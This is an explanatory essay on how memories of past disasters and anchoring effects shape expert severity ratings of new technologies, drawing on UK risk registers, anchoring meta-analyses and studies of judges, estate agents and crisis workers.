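# How Past Disasters Shape Expert Ratings of New Technology Risks

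## What is a severity rating, and where do past disasters enter it?

A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm an event does or would do, expressed as a level on an ordered scale, for instance from "minor" to "catastrophic". Governments use these ratings to decide which emergencies to prepare for, engineers use them to decide which faults to fix first, and AI researchers now use them to compare dangers that mostly have not happened yet. Risk is usually understood as a combination of severity and likelihood, the chance that the event happens within a stated period. *Safety Risk Matrices*, British safety guidance from the Ministry of Defence, puts the two on the axes of a grid, and managers use a hazard's place on the grid to decide what to treat first.

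For a familiar hazard, both halves can come from records. New technologies have short records or none, so people who judge them often compare them to a disaster of another kind. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in November 2026 of a "blackout" that AI would cause, and compared it to Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor accident in Soviet Ukraine. Earlier that year, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a "Hindenburg moment" for AI "very plausible", according to The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Neither man was giving a formal rating, but the same habit of comparison carries over into formal ratings, where its effects are harder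 to see.

### Levels and quantities

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the public version of a classified assessment, shows how officials rate a risk. The department responsible for a risk, such as a coastal flood, works with experts to define a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. The department then estimates the percentage chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. It also scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines the scores into one figure for "impact", the register's word for severity. Outside specialists challenge the result. For the most cross-cutting risks, the review groups include separate panels for subjects such as cyber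 attacks, natural hazards and behavioural science, according to an official briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

For deaths and money, the 2025 register gives these examples of what each level means:

| Level | Name | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
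| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Ordered levels like these form a severity scale. Each row gives a level description, the words or numbers that tell a rater what belongs in that level. A level's threshold is the point where it begins, so the threshold of level 4 is 201 deaths. "Threshold" also means the amount of harm at which a legal duty or company rule starts to apply. The 2026 edition still ends "moderate" at 200 deaths, going by the cyber scenarios in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

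Death tolls can be added or averaged, but severity levels only put outcomes in order. The upper limit of level 4 is 1,000 deaths, which is 25 times the level 2 limit of 40, not twice. Averaging levels can therefore mislead. If one risk would kill 50 people (level 3) and another would kill 50,000 (level 5), their average level is 4, which suggests a few hundred deaths, while their average death toll is about 25,000. The UK government averages levels in this way when it groups its most sensitive risks into a single point on the published grid. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists this sort of arithmetic among 24 problems with such grids, and would rather drop them and work with full quantities. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that organisations use the grids for everything from terrorism to highway construction, and that little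 research rigorously checks whether they improve decisions.

The width of a level matters as much as its number. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds, between which the experts see one another's answers. Their scale also has five levels, and an event with 300 deaths falls in the fourth, "severe", as it does on the British scale. But the fourth British level stops at 1,000 deaths and "severe" runs up to a million, so a 4 on one scale is barely comparable to a 4 on the other.

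### How a past disaster gets in

A reference event is a known disaster or incident that someone uses to judge another event. It can affect a rating through the expert's memory, through material the expert sees while answering, or through the scale itself.

An invented case helps to keep these apart. Suppose a faulty update to the software hospitals use to calculate drug doses would kill 300 people before anyone traced the cause. A panel of experts, who can't know that figure in advance, has to estimate the harm and place the failure on the British scale. Going by deaths alone, the correct rating is level 4.

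Two experts can rate the same case differently because they remember different disasters. One thinks of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. She remembers cancelled flights and failed payment terminals but hardly any deaths, so she rates the dosing failure level 2. Her colleague thinks of Bhopal, the 1984 gas leak in India that killed thousands, and rates it 5. Each comparison is apt in one respect and misleading in another. CrowdStrike resembles the dosing failure in its cause, and Bhopal resembles it, at most, in the way it killed people who had no warning. A disaster's fame is also a poor guide to its death toll. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, which would make it a "limited" event on the British scale, yet it is still a byword for technological disaster, presumably because it helped to end the passenger airship.

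Past disasters can also enter through the page a rater reads. Chapter 2 of an earlier edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, sets details of previous incidents beside the worst-case scenario for each risk. For flooding on the east coast, it lists the 307 deaths of 1953. Anyone who reads this before estimating the toll of the next such flood has an anchor, which is a value that a person considers before making an estimate and towards which the estimate may drift. (Survey designers often use "anchor" to mean a level description instead.) If the briefing for the dosing software mentions an older fault that killed 40 people, the panel may drift down to 150 deaths and choose level 3. If it mentions the flood, the panel may drift towards 307 and get the level right, but only by luck, since a flood has no bearing on drug doses.

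A past event can also supply the whole scenario that experts rate. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), a new entry called "digital resilience failure" draws on lessons from the July 2024 outage, and the entry on a national power cut draws on lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was based on influenza. Planners assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. Since Covid-19, the government has moved towards using several varied scenarios for a single risk.

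Suppose every expert on the panel knows the true figure of 300 deaths. Memory and briefing papers no longer matter, but the rating still depends on who wrote the level descriptions and what they had in mind. If the writers had started the top level at 100 deaths, because the worst software accident they knew of had killed about that many, the dosing failure would count as catastrophic. If they had been thinking of the 1918 influenza, started the top level at ten million deaths and stretched the others to match, it could count as minor. No expert has misjudged anything in either case, so questioning the experts would not reveal the influence of the past disaster.

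How much past disasters shaped a particular scale has to be checked in the record of how that scale was made. The British death bands end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, each five times the last, so they seem to come more from arithmetic than from past disasters. Someone still had to decide where the scale would end. Under the Ministry of Defence guidance, each axis should cover every outcome that people consider possible for the system, and past disasters are the most obvious evidence of what is possible.

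### Anchoring, availability and scope insensitivity

These three errors are easy to confuse, but the dosing software example shows how they differ. Anchoring happens when an estimate drifts towards a number considered beforehand, so the panel that has just read about 40 deaths guesses lower than it would have after reading about 4,000. Availability means judging an event likely or common because examples come easily to mind. An expert with vivid memories of July 2024 may therefore overstate the chance of a dosing failure, whatever she thinks its death toll would be. Scope insensitivity means that the response to harm grows much less than in proportion to the number of people harmed, as when an expert feels about as alarmed by 300 deaths as by 30,000.

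A rating alone cannot reveal scope insensitivity, because a scale with wide levels can also give very different harms similar ratings. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, 300 deaths and 900,000 deaths both count as "severe", so even a rater with a perfect sense of proportion would have to rate them the same. On the British scale, 300 and 30,000 deaths are one level apart. The government chose uneven steps so that very large differences would fit on one grid. Only the rater's underlying estimate, in deaths or money, can show whether the rater or the scale compressed the difference.

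Availability mostly concerns likelihood. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up, the errors in people's judgements correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the selective reporting of deaths in two newspapers.

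Professionals may do something similar. *Reasoning about extreme events*, a review for the insurance industry by Vasiljevic, Weick and colleagues, cites work that attributes the rise in premiums after Hurricane Andrew to how fresh the disaster was in insurers' minds. The review also finds that reinsurance prices tend to fall as a disaster recedes into the past, though it notes that spare capital in the market, rather than fading memory, may explain part of that fall.

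The share of residents in two Californian counties who thought earthquake insurance unnecessary fell from 34% before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake to 5% in 1990. In the same review, Vasiljevic and colleagues treat this as an example of availability. But the earthquake was also evidence about the local risk, and some residents may have correctly learned from it that the risk was higher than they had thought.

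### Why people look back at all

Past events are often the only data available. Raters use them to calculate a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened over a known period or number of chances. In Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, hazard experts assign likelihood from historical data and then refine it in discussion. Participants vote separately on severity, using an order-of-magnitude scale from "limited" to "catastrophic".

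For the dosing software, suppose that a country's 20 years of records contain one medical software failure that killed more than 200 people. If such failures arrive at a steady rate of one in 20 years, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/20), or about 22%. That scores 4 on the British likelihood scale, where 5–25% scores 4 and anything above 25% scores 5. With two such failures in the records, the chance would be about 39% and the score 5. With none, the formula gives zero, which nobody should believe. Using past disasters this way is legitimate, but the evidence is very thin, since one more failure in the records would raise the score by a level.

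Ignoring a reference event can be expensive too. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, many American commercial insurance policies still covered terrorism without naming it as a separate peril, according to Vasiljevic and colleagues. The attacks of 2001 then cost the industry $35 billion in claims. An insurer who had dwelt on the 1993 bombing would have priced the risk better, even though a psychologist would have seen this as availability bias.

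Vasiljevic and colleagues point out that the shortage of historical data makes rare events difficult to judge and increases the effect of availability, so raters rely most on a remembered disaster when they have the least data to check it against. The flood of 1953 is good evidence about the next storm surge on the same coast, provided that the rater allows for better defences and a larger population, but it is not evidence about drug doses. Most comparisons that people make for new technologies, such as CrowdStrike with the dosing software or Chernobyl with AI, fall somewhere between those two. For each of them, the question is when the reference event informs a rating and when it distorts it.

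## How does a number seen first change a later estimate?

A past disaster usually carries some information about a new hazard, which makes it hard to tell learning from distortion. Psychologists get around this by showing people a number that carries no information. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment. The experimenter spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at a number between 0 and 100, then asked people whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was higher or lower than that number. People then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

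In most later experiments, people also compare a quantity with an anchor and then estimate it. A rough way to compare the results is to divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. In the wheel experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, which gives about 36%. The result would have been 0% if people had ignored the wheel and 100% if they had copied its number.

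People can also anchor on a number they work out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw it written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers, which have a larger product in the descending version, and then raised the result by too little. An expert who starts with a remembered accident and scales it up to fit a new technology does something similar.

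### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, pools 2,601 results, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect, measured as Hedges' g, is 0.825. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, with a small correction for small samples. If answers follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that about 80% of the people who saw the high anchor gave answers above the low-anchor group's average. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but the effect stays large after they correct for it.

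The average hides a lot of variation. About 94% of the differences between results reflect real differences between the studies, such as the kind of anchor or the question, and not chance. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, in several situations:

- The number is incidental, meaning that people see it but never compare it with the thing they are judging.
- The anchor belongs to another dimension, such as a weight shown before a question about height.
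- The anchor is openly random.
- People have an incentive to be accurate, or have had some help in resisting the bias.

Most of these exceptions are of little help to people who rate disasters. When a briefing paper on hospital dosing software mentions an older fault that killed 40 people, that number is in the same units as the rater's estimate, and an official chose it because it seemed relevant. The page number and the project budget in the same briefing should distort the estimate much less.

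In *Hazard Perception and Anchoring*, Nagaya and Nakayachi (2015) asked people to estimate the number of sufferers in a disaster, and found anchoring even when the number they saw first had no meaningful connection to the question. But this incidental kind of anchoring is weak or absent in the pooled research, and several studies of it have failed to replicate, so a single positive result shouldn't count for much.

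The evidence on incentives also conflicts. Incentives reduce anchoring in the pooled literature, but studies that pay for accuracy may differ from the others in many ways besides payment. A better test is a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people in which the researchers varied the conditions themselves, and incentives made little or no difference there, according to *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis that included the same experiment, has the same conflict. So the threat of embarrassment over a bad rating probably won't protect an official panel by itself.

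The experiment also showed that more extreme anchors had a larger effect, which is a concern for anyone who uses famous disasters as comparisons. Less informative anchors had a smaller effect, and people who felt they knew the subject were influenced less, though this doesn't settle whether professional expertise protects people. Mental load increased anchoring in this experiment, but Röseler (2024) found no such effect in three replications with 657 people, and also found no effect from warning people in advance. Anchoring itself replicates reliably, but findings about what strengthens or weakens it often don't.

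*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for something and found a moderate anchoring effect, weaker than early studies had reported. Estimating death tolls is a different task, which an older experiment tested directly.

### Fifty thousand car deaths or a thousand electrocutions

Yudkowsky describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease. That study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), included five experiments. For the third, the researchers recruited 74 people through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper and gave them an alphabetical list of 41 causes of death, along with the yearly American toll for one of them. Forty people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year, and the other 34 learned that electrocution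 killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly right. Each person then estimated the yearly toll of the other 40 causes, and the researchers encouraged them to revise their answers until the whole list was consistent.

The researchers dropped four people whose answers were wildly high or low. They averaged the rest with geometric means, which keep a few enormous guesses from dominating. The group that knew the car figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. These are some of the averages, with the ratio between the groups:

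| Cause of death | Recorded deaths per year | Estimate after "1,000 electrocutions" | Estimate after "50,000 car deaths" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 88 | 379 | 4.3 |
| Polio | 17 | 47 | 202 | 4.3 |
| Lightning | 107 | 64 | 128 | 2.0 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,425 | 1,989 | 1.4 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 3,691 | 8,441 | 2.3 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 4,737 | 10,668 | 2.3 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 43,772 | 47,523 | 1.1 |

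The car group's estimate was about twice as high for a typical cause, between four and five times as high for some of the rarest causes, and about the same for the largest. The two starting figures, 1,000 and 50,000, differed by a factor of 50, so most of that difference did not carry over to the estimates. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling covers a little over a sixth of the distance between them.

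Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that anchoring explained the difference, but their experiment can't separate bias from learning as cleanly as one that uses a wheel of fortune. Both figures were true, and the instructions told people to use them as a standard. Someone who didn't know how many Americans die of anything in a year could reasonably conclude from the car figure that the other numbers are large too. There was also no group without a starting figure, so we can't tell which group's estimates shifted. The car group came closer to the truth on strokes, which both groups badly underestimated, but was further off on botulism, which both overestimated.

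The two groups ranked the causes in nearly the same order. The correlation between their average estimates (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.98, so the starting figure raised or lowered the estimates overall but had little effect on the ranking. This shift would matter little to an agency that only wants to know which of its risks is worst, provided that everyone on the panel had read the same briefing. It would matter more to an agency that assigns risks to fixed levels. With the British scale's fivefold steps, a doubling would push roughly 43% of estimates over a threshold, if the estimates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Doubling an estimate of 300 deaths to 600 would leave it in level 4, but doubling 600 to 1,200 would make it catastrophic. On the much wider levels that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks, a doubling would rarely change the rating.

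A panel that rates many hazards in one sitting can also produce its own anchors. In *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, a later experiment on people's own risks of death, giving people one survey after another could produce anchoring, which may explain why the results differed markedly from those of an earlier study. By the same logic, a hazard rated right after an influenza pandemic may get a different number than it would after a train crash.

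### Insufficient adjustment

Psychologists agree that estimates move toward a number seen first, but they disagree about what changes in a person's mind. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from this number, the anchor, and adjust too little. Someone who sees 65 on the wheel might think that 65% is too high for Africa's share of United Nations members, try 55%, find that still too high, and stop at 45% because it seems possible. Someone who starts from 10 moves upward and stops at 25% for the same reason. Both may believe that the answer is between 25% and 45%, but they report opposite ends of that range.

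Tversky and Kahneman applied the idea to technology. For a system that fails if any essential part fails, such as a nuclear reactor, a natural starting point for estimating the risk is the small chance that a single part fails. If the system has 100 essential parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, its chance of failing is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A person who starts from 1% and adjusts too little will greatly underestimate the risk.

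They also used anchoring to explain, at least in part, why experts who give ranges make them too narrow. In most studies, when people chose limits that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, it fell outside them for about 30% of questions. To find an upper limit, a person naturally starts with a best guess and raises it, but not by enough.

If people adjust step by step from an anchor, rushing them should leave them closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal model, in which total adjustment depends on the number of steps, their size and the length of the pauses between them. Four preregistered studies with 898 people tested the model's prediction about time. In one, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints at half or twice the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567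 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones. A time limit did not make this gap significantly wider, even though the rushed group finished in less than half the time. However, the rushed group did not report feeling more time pressure, which weakens that test. The other three studies limited the time for each question instead, and found no effect of time either.

Röseler and colleagues would discard this version of the model, although they still think adjustment is the most promising idea in the field. They cite experiments in which people wrote down every step of a price negotiation and moved away from the anchor in one direction, by smaller and smaller amounts. The results of the 1,968-person experiment also fit adjustment, or explanations based on random error, better than they fit selective recall.

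### Selective recall

On this account, which psychologists call selective accessibility, the comparison question biases the later estimate by changing which facts come to mind. Suppose someone asks a hospital safety expert whether a dosing failure would kill more or fewer than 4,000 people. To answer, she briefly considers whether 4,000 could be right and looks for facts that would fit, such as the number of hospitals that use the software and how long a wrong dose can go unnoticed. If the question mentions four people instead, she thinks of the pharmacists who check prescriptions by hand. These facts are still easy to recall when she makes her estimate a moment later, so the estimate leans towards the anchor. The facts are true, but they are an uneven sample of what she knows, so she really does expect a larger or smaller disaster.

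Selective recall would explain why anchoring effects can last. Some experiments have found them a week later, and one study of what people would pay for goods found them eight weeks later. But Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified because other teams failed to find the effects it predicts, and the 1,968-person experiment also fits it poorly.

### Scale distortion

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor often changes how people use the numbers without changing what they believe. In one of their studies, described by Harris and Speekenbrink in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* (2016), people estimated the weight of a giraffe in pounds. Those who first estimated a blue whale's weight in pounds gave higher answers than those with no anchor. Estimating the whale's weight in tons first made no difference to the giraffe estimates.

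If thinking about a whale made people imagine a heavier giraffe, the third group, who gave the whale's weight in tons, should have given high estimates too. Frederick and Mochon argue that all three groups pictured much the same giraffe. On their account, using a huge number of pounds for the whale made 1,000 pounds seem a modest weight, so people needed a larger number to describe the giraffe. The people who answered in tons had not used pounds yet, so their sense of a pound did not change.

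Harris and Speekenbrink reproduced this pattern with an elephant as the anchor and more than 800 people. People given no anchor estimated a giraffe's weight at 1,131 pounds on average. Those who first estimated an elephant's weight in pounds said 1,488, while those who first estimated it in tons said 1,065, about the same as with no anchor. When Harris and Speekenbrink also asked whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant, a question Frederick and Mochon had left out, the estimate rose to about 1,590 pounds whether people had judged the elephant in pounds or in tons.

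Scale distortion could still explain this result if people converted the tons to pounds in their heads. So in another experiment Harris and Speekenbrink asked for the weight of a wolf, then whether a giraffe weighs more or less than a wolf, and then for the giraffe's *height*. The average answer was 16.5 feet, compared with 19.8 feet from people who had not thought about wolves. Pounds can't be converted to feet, so the comparison seems to have made people picture a smaller giraffe. The effect also appeared when a random number generator supplied the weight.

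Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, challenged the theory in another way. If an anchor works by distorting the scale, the most recent number on that scale should matter most. He had 512 people in Prague spin a kind of slot machine that produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, then say whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for 13 objects with 13 different numbers, and only then estimated the size of each object, in the same order. Twelve other questions in metres therefore always came between an anchor and its estimate.

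The old anchors still affected estimates for all 13 objects, and going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised an estimate by about 234 metres. The anchor for the previous object had no detectable effect. The estimate that people had just written down had at most a small effect, about 35 metres for every 1,000, which may only mean that people tend to give similar answers in a row. Bahník concluded that scale distortion is not the main cause of anchoring in the standard experiment. He allowed that it might still play a part, because people may have remembered each anchor and recalled it when its object came up again, or treated tower heights and ship lengths as separate scales. He also noted that scale distortion explains well why one estimate affects the next, which selective recall does not.

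Together, these experiments suggest that an earlier number can affect a later estimate in two ways. When people judge one object after another, the numbers they have just used can shift their next estimate without much change in what they believe about the object. When they have to compare the object directly with the anchor, their belief seems to change, or at least they adjust from the anchor in a way that still affects their estimate when the units change.

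### The same belief at a different level

Suppose an expert is rating the dosing failure, which has a true toll of 300 deaths and so belongs in level 4. She thinks anything from 100 to 2,000 deaths is plausible. If she adjusts upward from an older fault that killed 40, she may stop at 100 and choose level 3. If she adjusts downward from a disaster that killed 4,000, she may stop at 2,000 and choose level 5. The less she knows, the wider her range and the larger the possible error, so ratings of new technologies are the most vulnerable. If she reported the whole range, the starting number would make little difference.

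If selective recall is the cause, a briefing on Chernobyl could remind the expert of the delays and concealment that followed the explosion, and then of how a hospital might miss or hide its own errors. She would then expect more deaths, and she should also want the software recalled faster and a larger budget for testing it. Whether this is a distortion depends on whether hospitals actually behave that way.

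If scale distortion is right, she may pick a different level even though her beliefs stay the same. Suppose that reading about a small accident lowers the numbers she uses by 40%. With 300 deaths in mind, she would write down 180, which is level 3. If a large disaster had the same effect as the elephant in Harris and Speekenbrink's replication, it would raise her estimate by about a third. She would then write down about 1,050 deaths instead of 800, which would move the event from "significant" to "catastrophic".

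Mentioning a past disaster could also lower later ratings. If the briefing gives no death toll and presents Chernobyl only as an example of "catastrophic", a few hundred deaths in hospitals may look merely "moderate" by comparison. This is an extrapolation from experiments with animals and buildings, which did not use severity levels. A scale that relies on words leaves more room for such a shift than one that gives a range of deaths for each level.

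The form of the answer may also affect anchoring. In the studies by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring was strong when people typed in numbers, inconsistent when they marked a point on a visual scale, and absent when they chose between two options. A five-level rating falls somewhere between those tasks, so it could be less prone to anchoring than a death toll written as a number, but two studies are too little evidence to assume so.

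Asking a second question that doesn't use the same scale can help show whether an anchor has changed a belief or only a number. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) studied choices as well as estimates. Frederick and Mochon, who cite the study in support of their theory, report that the anchors changed estimates of medical risk but not the actions that people recommended. A risk panel could ask its members both which level the dosing failure belongs in and how much they would spend to prevent it. If reading about Chernobyl changes the level but not the spending, the panel has probably changed how it uses the scale rather than how serious it thinks the hazard is.

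## Does expertise protect against anchoring?

Most people in anchoring experiments are students or members of the public, who know little about the quantities they estimate, such as how many Americans die of botulism. Officials and engineers who rate hazards know far more about their subject, which should make them less prone to anchoring. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, give two reasons why expertise might protect judges. Their training helps them set irrelevant information aside, and they know many earlier cases that supply other numbers for comparison. Similarly, an engineer who has studied fifty software failures should rely less on the one in the briefing paper. But expertise could also strengthen anchoring through selective recall, because an expert knows more facts that would support whatever number comes up.

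### Estate agents, judges and relief workers

In the classic test, Northcraft and Neale (1987) showed estate agents and students different listing prices for a local property and asked them what it was worth. *The Anchoring Effect* (Townson, 2019), a meta-analysis of 84 results, expresses each result as a correlation, r, between the anchor people saw and their estimate. An r of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an r near 1 means it explains almost all the differences between people's answers. In Northcraft and Neale's first experiment, r was 0.60 for 21 agents and 0.64 for 48 students. In their second, it was 0.52 for 47 agents and 0.60 for 54 students.

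The agents were therefore nearly as susceptible as the students. However, a listing price carries some information, because sellers usually have an idea of what their house is worth. An agent would be right to give it some weight, though less than a student who knows nothing about local prices should.

Some experiments on judges and prosecutors avoid this problem by using numbers that carry no information. In studies by Birte Englich and her colleagues, legal professionals read about a criminal case, saw or heard a suggested prison sentence, and then chose their own. The suggestion came from a prosecutor, a journalist or, in one case, a computing student. The participants' sentences moved towards the suggestion even when they knew that the prosecutor's demand was random. The best-known of these papers, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), contains three experiments with 42, 39 and 52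 participants. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effects at 0.83, 0.71 and 0.80, measured as Cohen's d, which is almost the same as Hedges' g. Schley and Weingarten's average, pooled from research mostly on ordinary people, is 0.825.

Judges also have trouble ignoring numbers they are legally required to disregard. Wistrich and colleagues (2005) gave judges a case in which a figure appeared in inadmissible evidence, and the figure still affected the damages they awarded, with effects of 0.58 and 0.86 in two comparisons. A risk panel might have the same trouble if its chair reads out the death toll of a famous accident and then asks everyone to disregard it.

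Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, including 2,177 legal professionals. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for lay people. Anchors affected professionals slightly less in both comparisons, but either difference could easily be due to chance. These effects are probably overestimates, since correcting for publication bias lowered the overall average from 0.58 to 0.40 in the first comparison and from 0.91 to 0.62 in the second.

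The same review gives little reason to think that a fixed scale prevents anchoring. Some of the studies limited the answers, for instance to the sentences the law allows, while others let people name any sum of money. The anchoring effect was larger with limits in one kind of study and smaller in the other, but neither difference was significant, and the effect was substantial in both. A severity scale also has a fixed top and bottom, although its few wide levels could hide a small shift.

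None of these professionals dealt with disasters. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2022) came closer in *The influence of cognitive bias on crisis decision-making*, which tested humanitarian workers recruited through Twitter and LinkedIn. The 21 experts had almost 11 years' experience on average, and the anchoring results include 19 of them. The United Nations had given countries between $60,000 and $58 million each for their response to Covid-19. Participants saw one of these two figures and estimated the average per country. Government and non-profit workers and members of the public, both recruited online, did the same task.

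| Group | People | Average estimate after $60,000 | Average estimate after $58 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 309 | $30.32 million | $87.66 million | 2.9 |
| Government and non-profit workers | 39 | $11.42 million | $86.10 million | 7.5 |
| Crisis experts | 19 | $11.42 million | $17.96 million | 1.6 |

The experts' estimates differed by much less than those of the other groups, but the difference was still statistically significant. The other two groups' averages after the high anchor were larger than the largest sum any country received, which suggests that some people did not understand what the $58 million figure was. (The identical $11.42 million in two rows may be a misprint.)

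Paulus and colleagues concluded that anchoring was equally strong in all three groups because a statistical test found no significant difference between them. But the test included only 19 experts, so it could have missed a large difference. A few enormous guesses could also have inflated the averages of the other groups. The experiment shows that experienced crisis workers can anchor, but not whether they anchor more or less than other people.

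The experts also rated their own decisions as less biased than other people's, on average across eight biases. The gap was smaller than among the public, but it suggests that specialists on a panel can't be relied on to notice when a number has influenced them.

### A review that found the opposite

Townson concluded that expertise makes anchoring worse. The average r was 0.504 across 14 samples of experts and 0.378 across 50 samples of amateurs, a statistically significant difference. In legal studies alone, the average was 0.439 for experts and 0.362 for amateurs. Townson gives an explanation similar to selective recall, but adds that experts think about the anchor more thoroughly than amateurs do.

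But the comparison is mostly between studies in which experts and amateurs answered different questions. Much of the gap also comes from one sample, the 191 doctors in the study by Brewer and colleagues, whose r of 0.73 is the highest of the 14. Without them, the experts' average falls to about 0.43, and the remaining gap is small enough to be chance. Even the doctors' result may not mean that their beliefs changed, since the anchors did not change the actions that people in that study recommended.

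The way r works may also make experts look more susceptible than they are. It compares the shift in the estimates with the spread of the answers, and experts tend to agree with one another more than amateurs do. Suppose that both groups estimate the death toll of the hospital dosing failure, half after reading about a fault that killed 40 people and half after reading about one that killed 4,000:

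| Group | Average after 40 deaths | Average after 4,000 deaths | Typical spread | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Experts | 250 | 350 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

The experts have the higher r, although their estimates moved by 100 deaths and the amateurs' moved by 800. Townson expected experts' answers to vary less but could not correct for it. If professionals' answers also varied less in the legal studies, the small advantage that Bystranowski and colleagues found for them may be an underestimate.

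It is better to compare experts and amateurs who did similar tasks in the same paper. Northcraft and Neale's agents anchored slightly less than the students. In Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), the anchoring effect (r) was 0.27 for 73 finance professionals and 0.63 for 139 amateurs. The legal experiments in Englich and Soder (2009) gave mixed results, with experts anchoring more than amateurs in one pair of experiments (0.48 against 0.28) and less in the other (0.40 against 0.53).

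The two reviews also differ on who counts as an expert. Bystranowski and colleagues grouped law students with the professionals, while Townson generally grouped students with the amateurs. Townson's review has only 396 legal experts because it left out every study that compared an anchor with no anchor. The larger review is the better guide to legal decisions, and it suggests that expertise has a small benefit or none.

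### Training people to be experts

Professionals differ from other people in many ways besides what they know, such as age, confidence and interest in the task, which makes the effect of expertise hard to isolate. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, presented in 2025, Mayer and Rebholz instead trained some participants in a perceptual estimation task, left others untrained, and then showed both groups anchors. In two preregistered experiments with 567 people in total, the trained participants anchored less. More extreme anchors had a larger effect, as in the experiment with 1,968 people described earlier.

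This is stronger evidence about cause than either review can offer, but it concerns an unusual kind of expertise. The training prepared people to estimate the same quantity they were then tested on, and few professionals get that kind of preparation. Estate agents learn what houses sell for, usually within months, but judges never find out what the correct sentence was. People who rate new technologies are in a worse position still. An engineer may know everything about how dosing software works but never have seen it kill anyone, and so have had no chance to practise estimating its death tolls. The training experiments have a clear link only to the skill of judging how much harm a system does when it fails, which is different from knowing how the system works.

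Much of the evidence could fit together if practice at estimating a quantity reduces anchoring but general knowledge of the subject does not. Practice would narrow the range of answers that seem plausible, so the anchor would have less effect. This may also explain why the finance professionals did so much better than amateurs, since markets correct bad estimates quickly, although the judges' results fit this account only loosely.

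Another possible explanation is that experts respond more to anchors that look relevant. A listing price or a past accident brings much more of an expert's knowledge to mind than a random number does. Townson found an average r of 0.466 in four legal studies whose anchors came with a reason, and 0.313 in six whose anchors were plainly irrelevant. Among the legal experts, r was 0.33 to 0.38 in the three experiments by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, whose anchors Townson classed as meaningless, and 0.53 for the judges in the study by Wistrich and colleagues.

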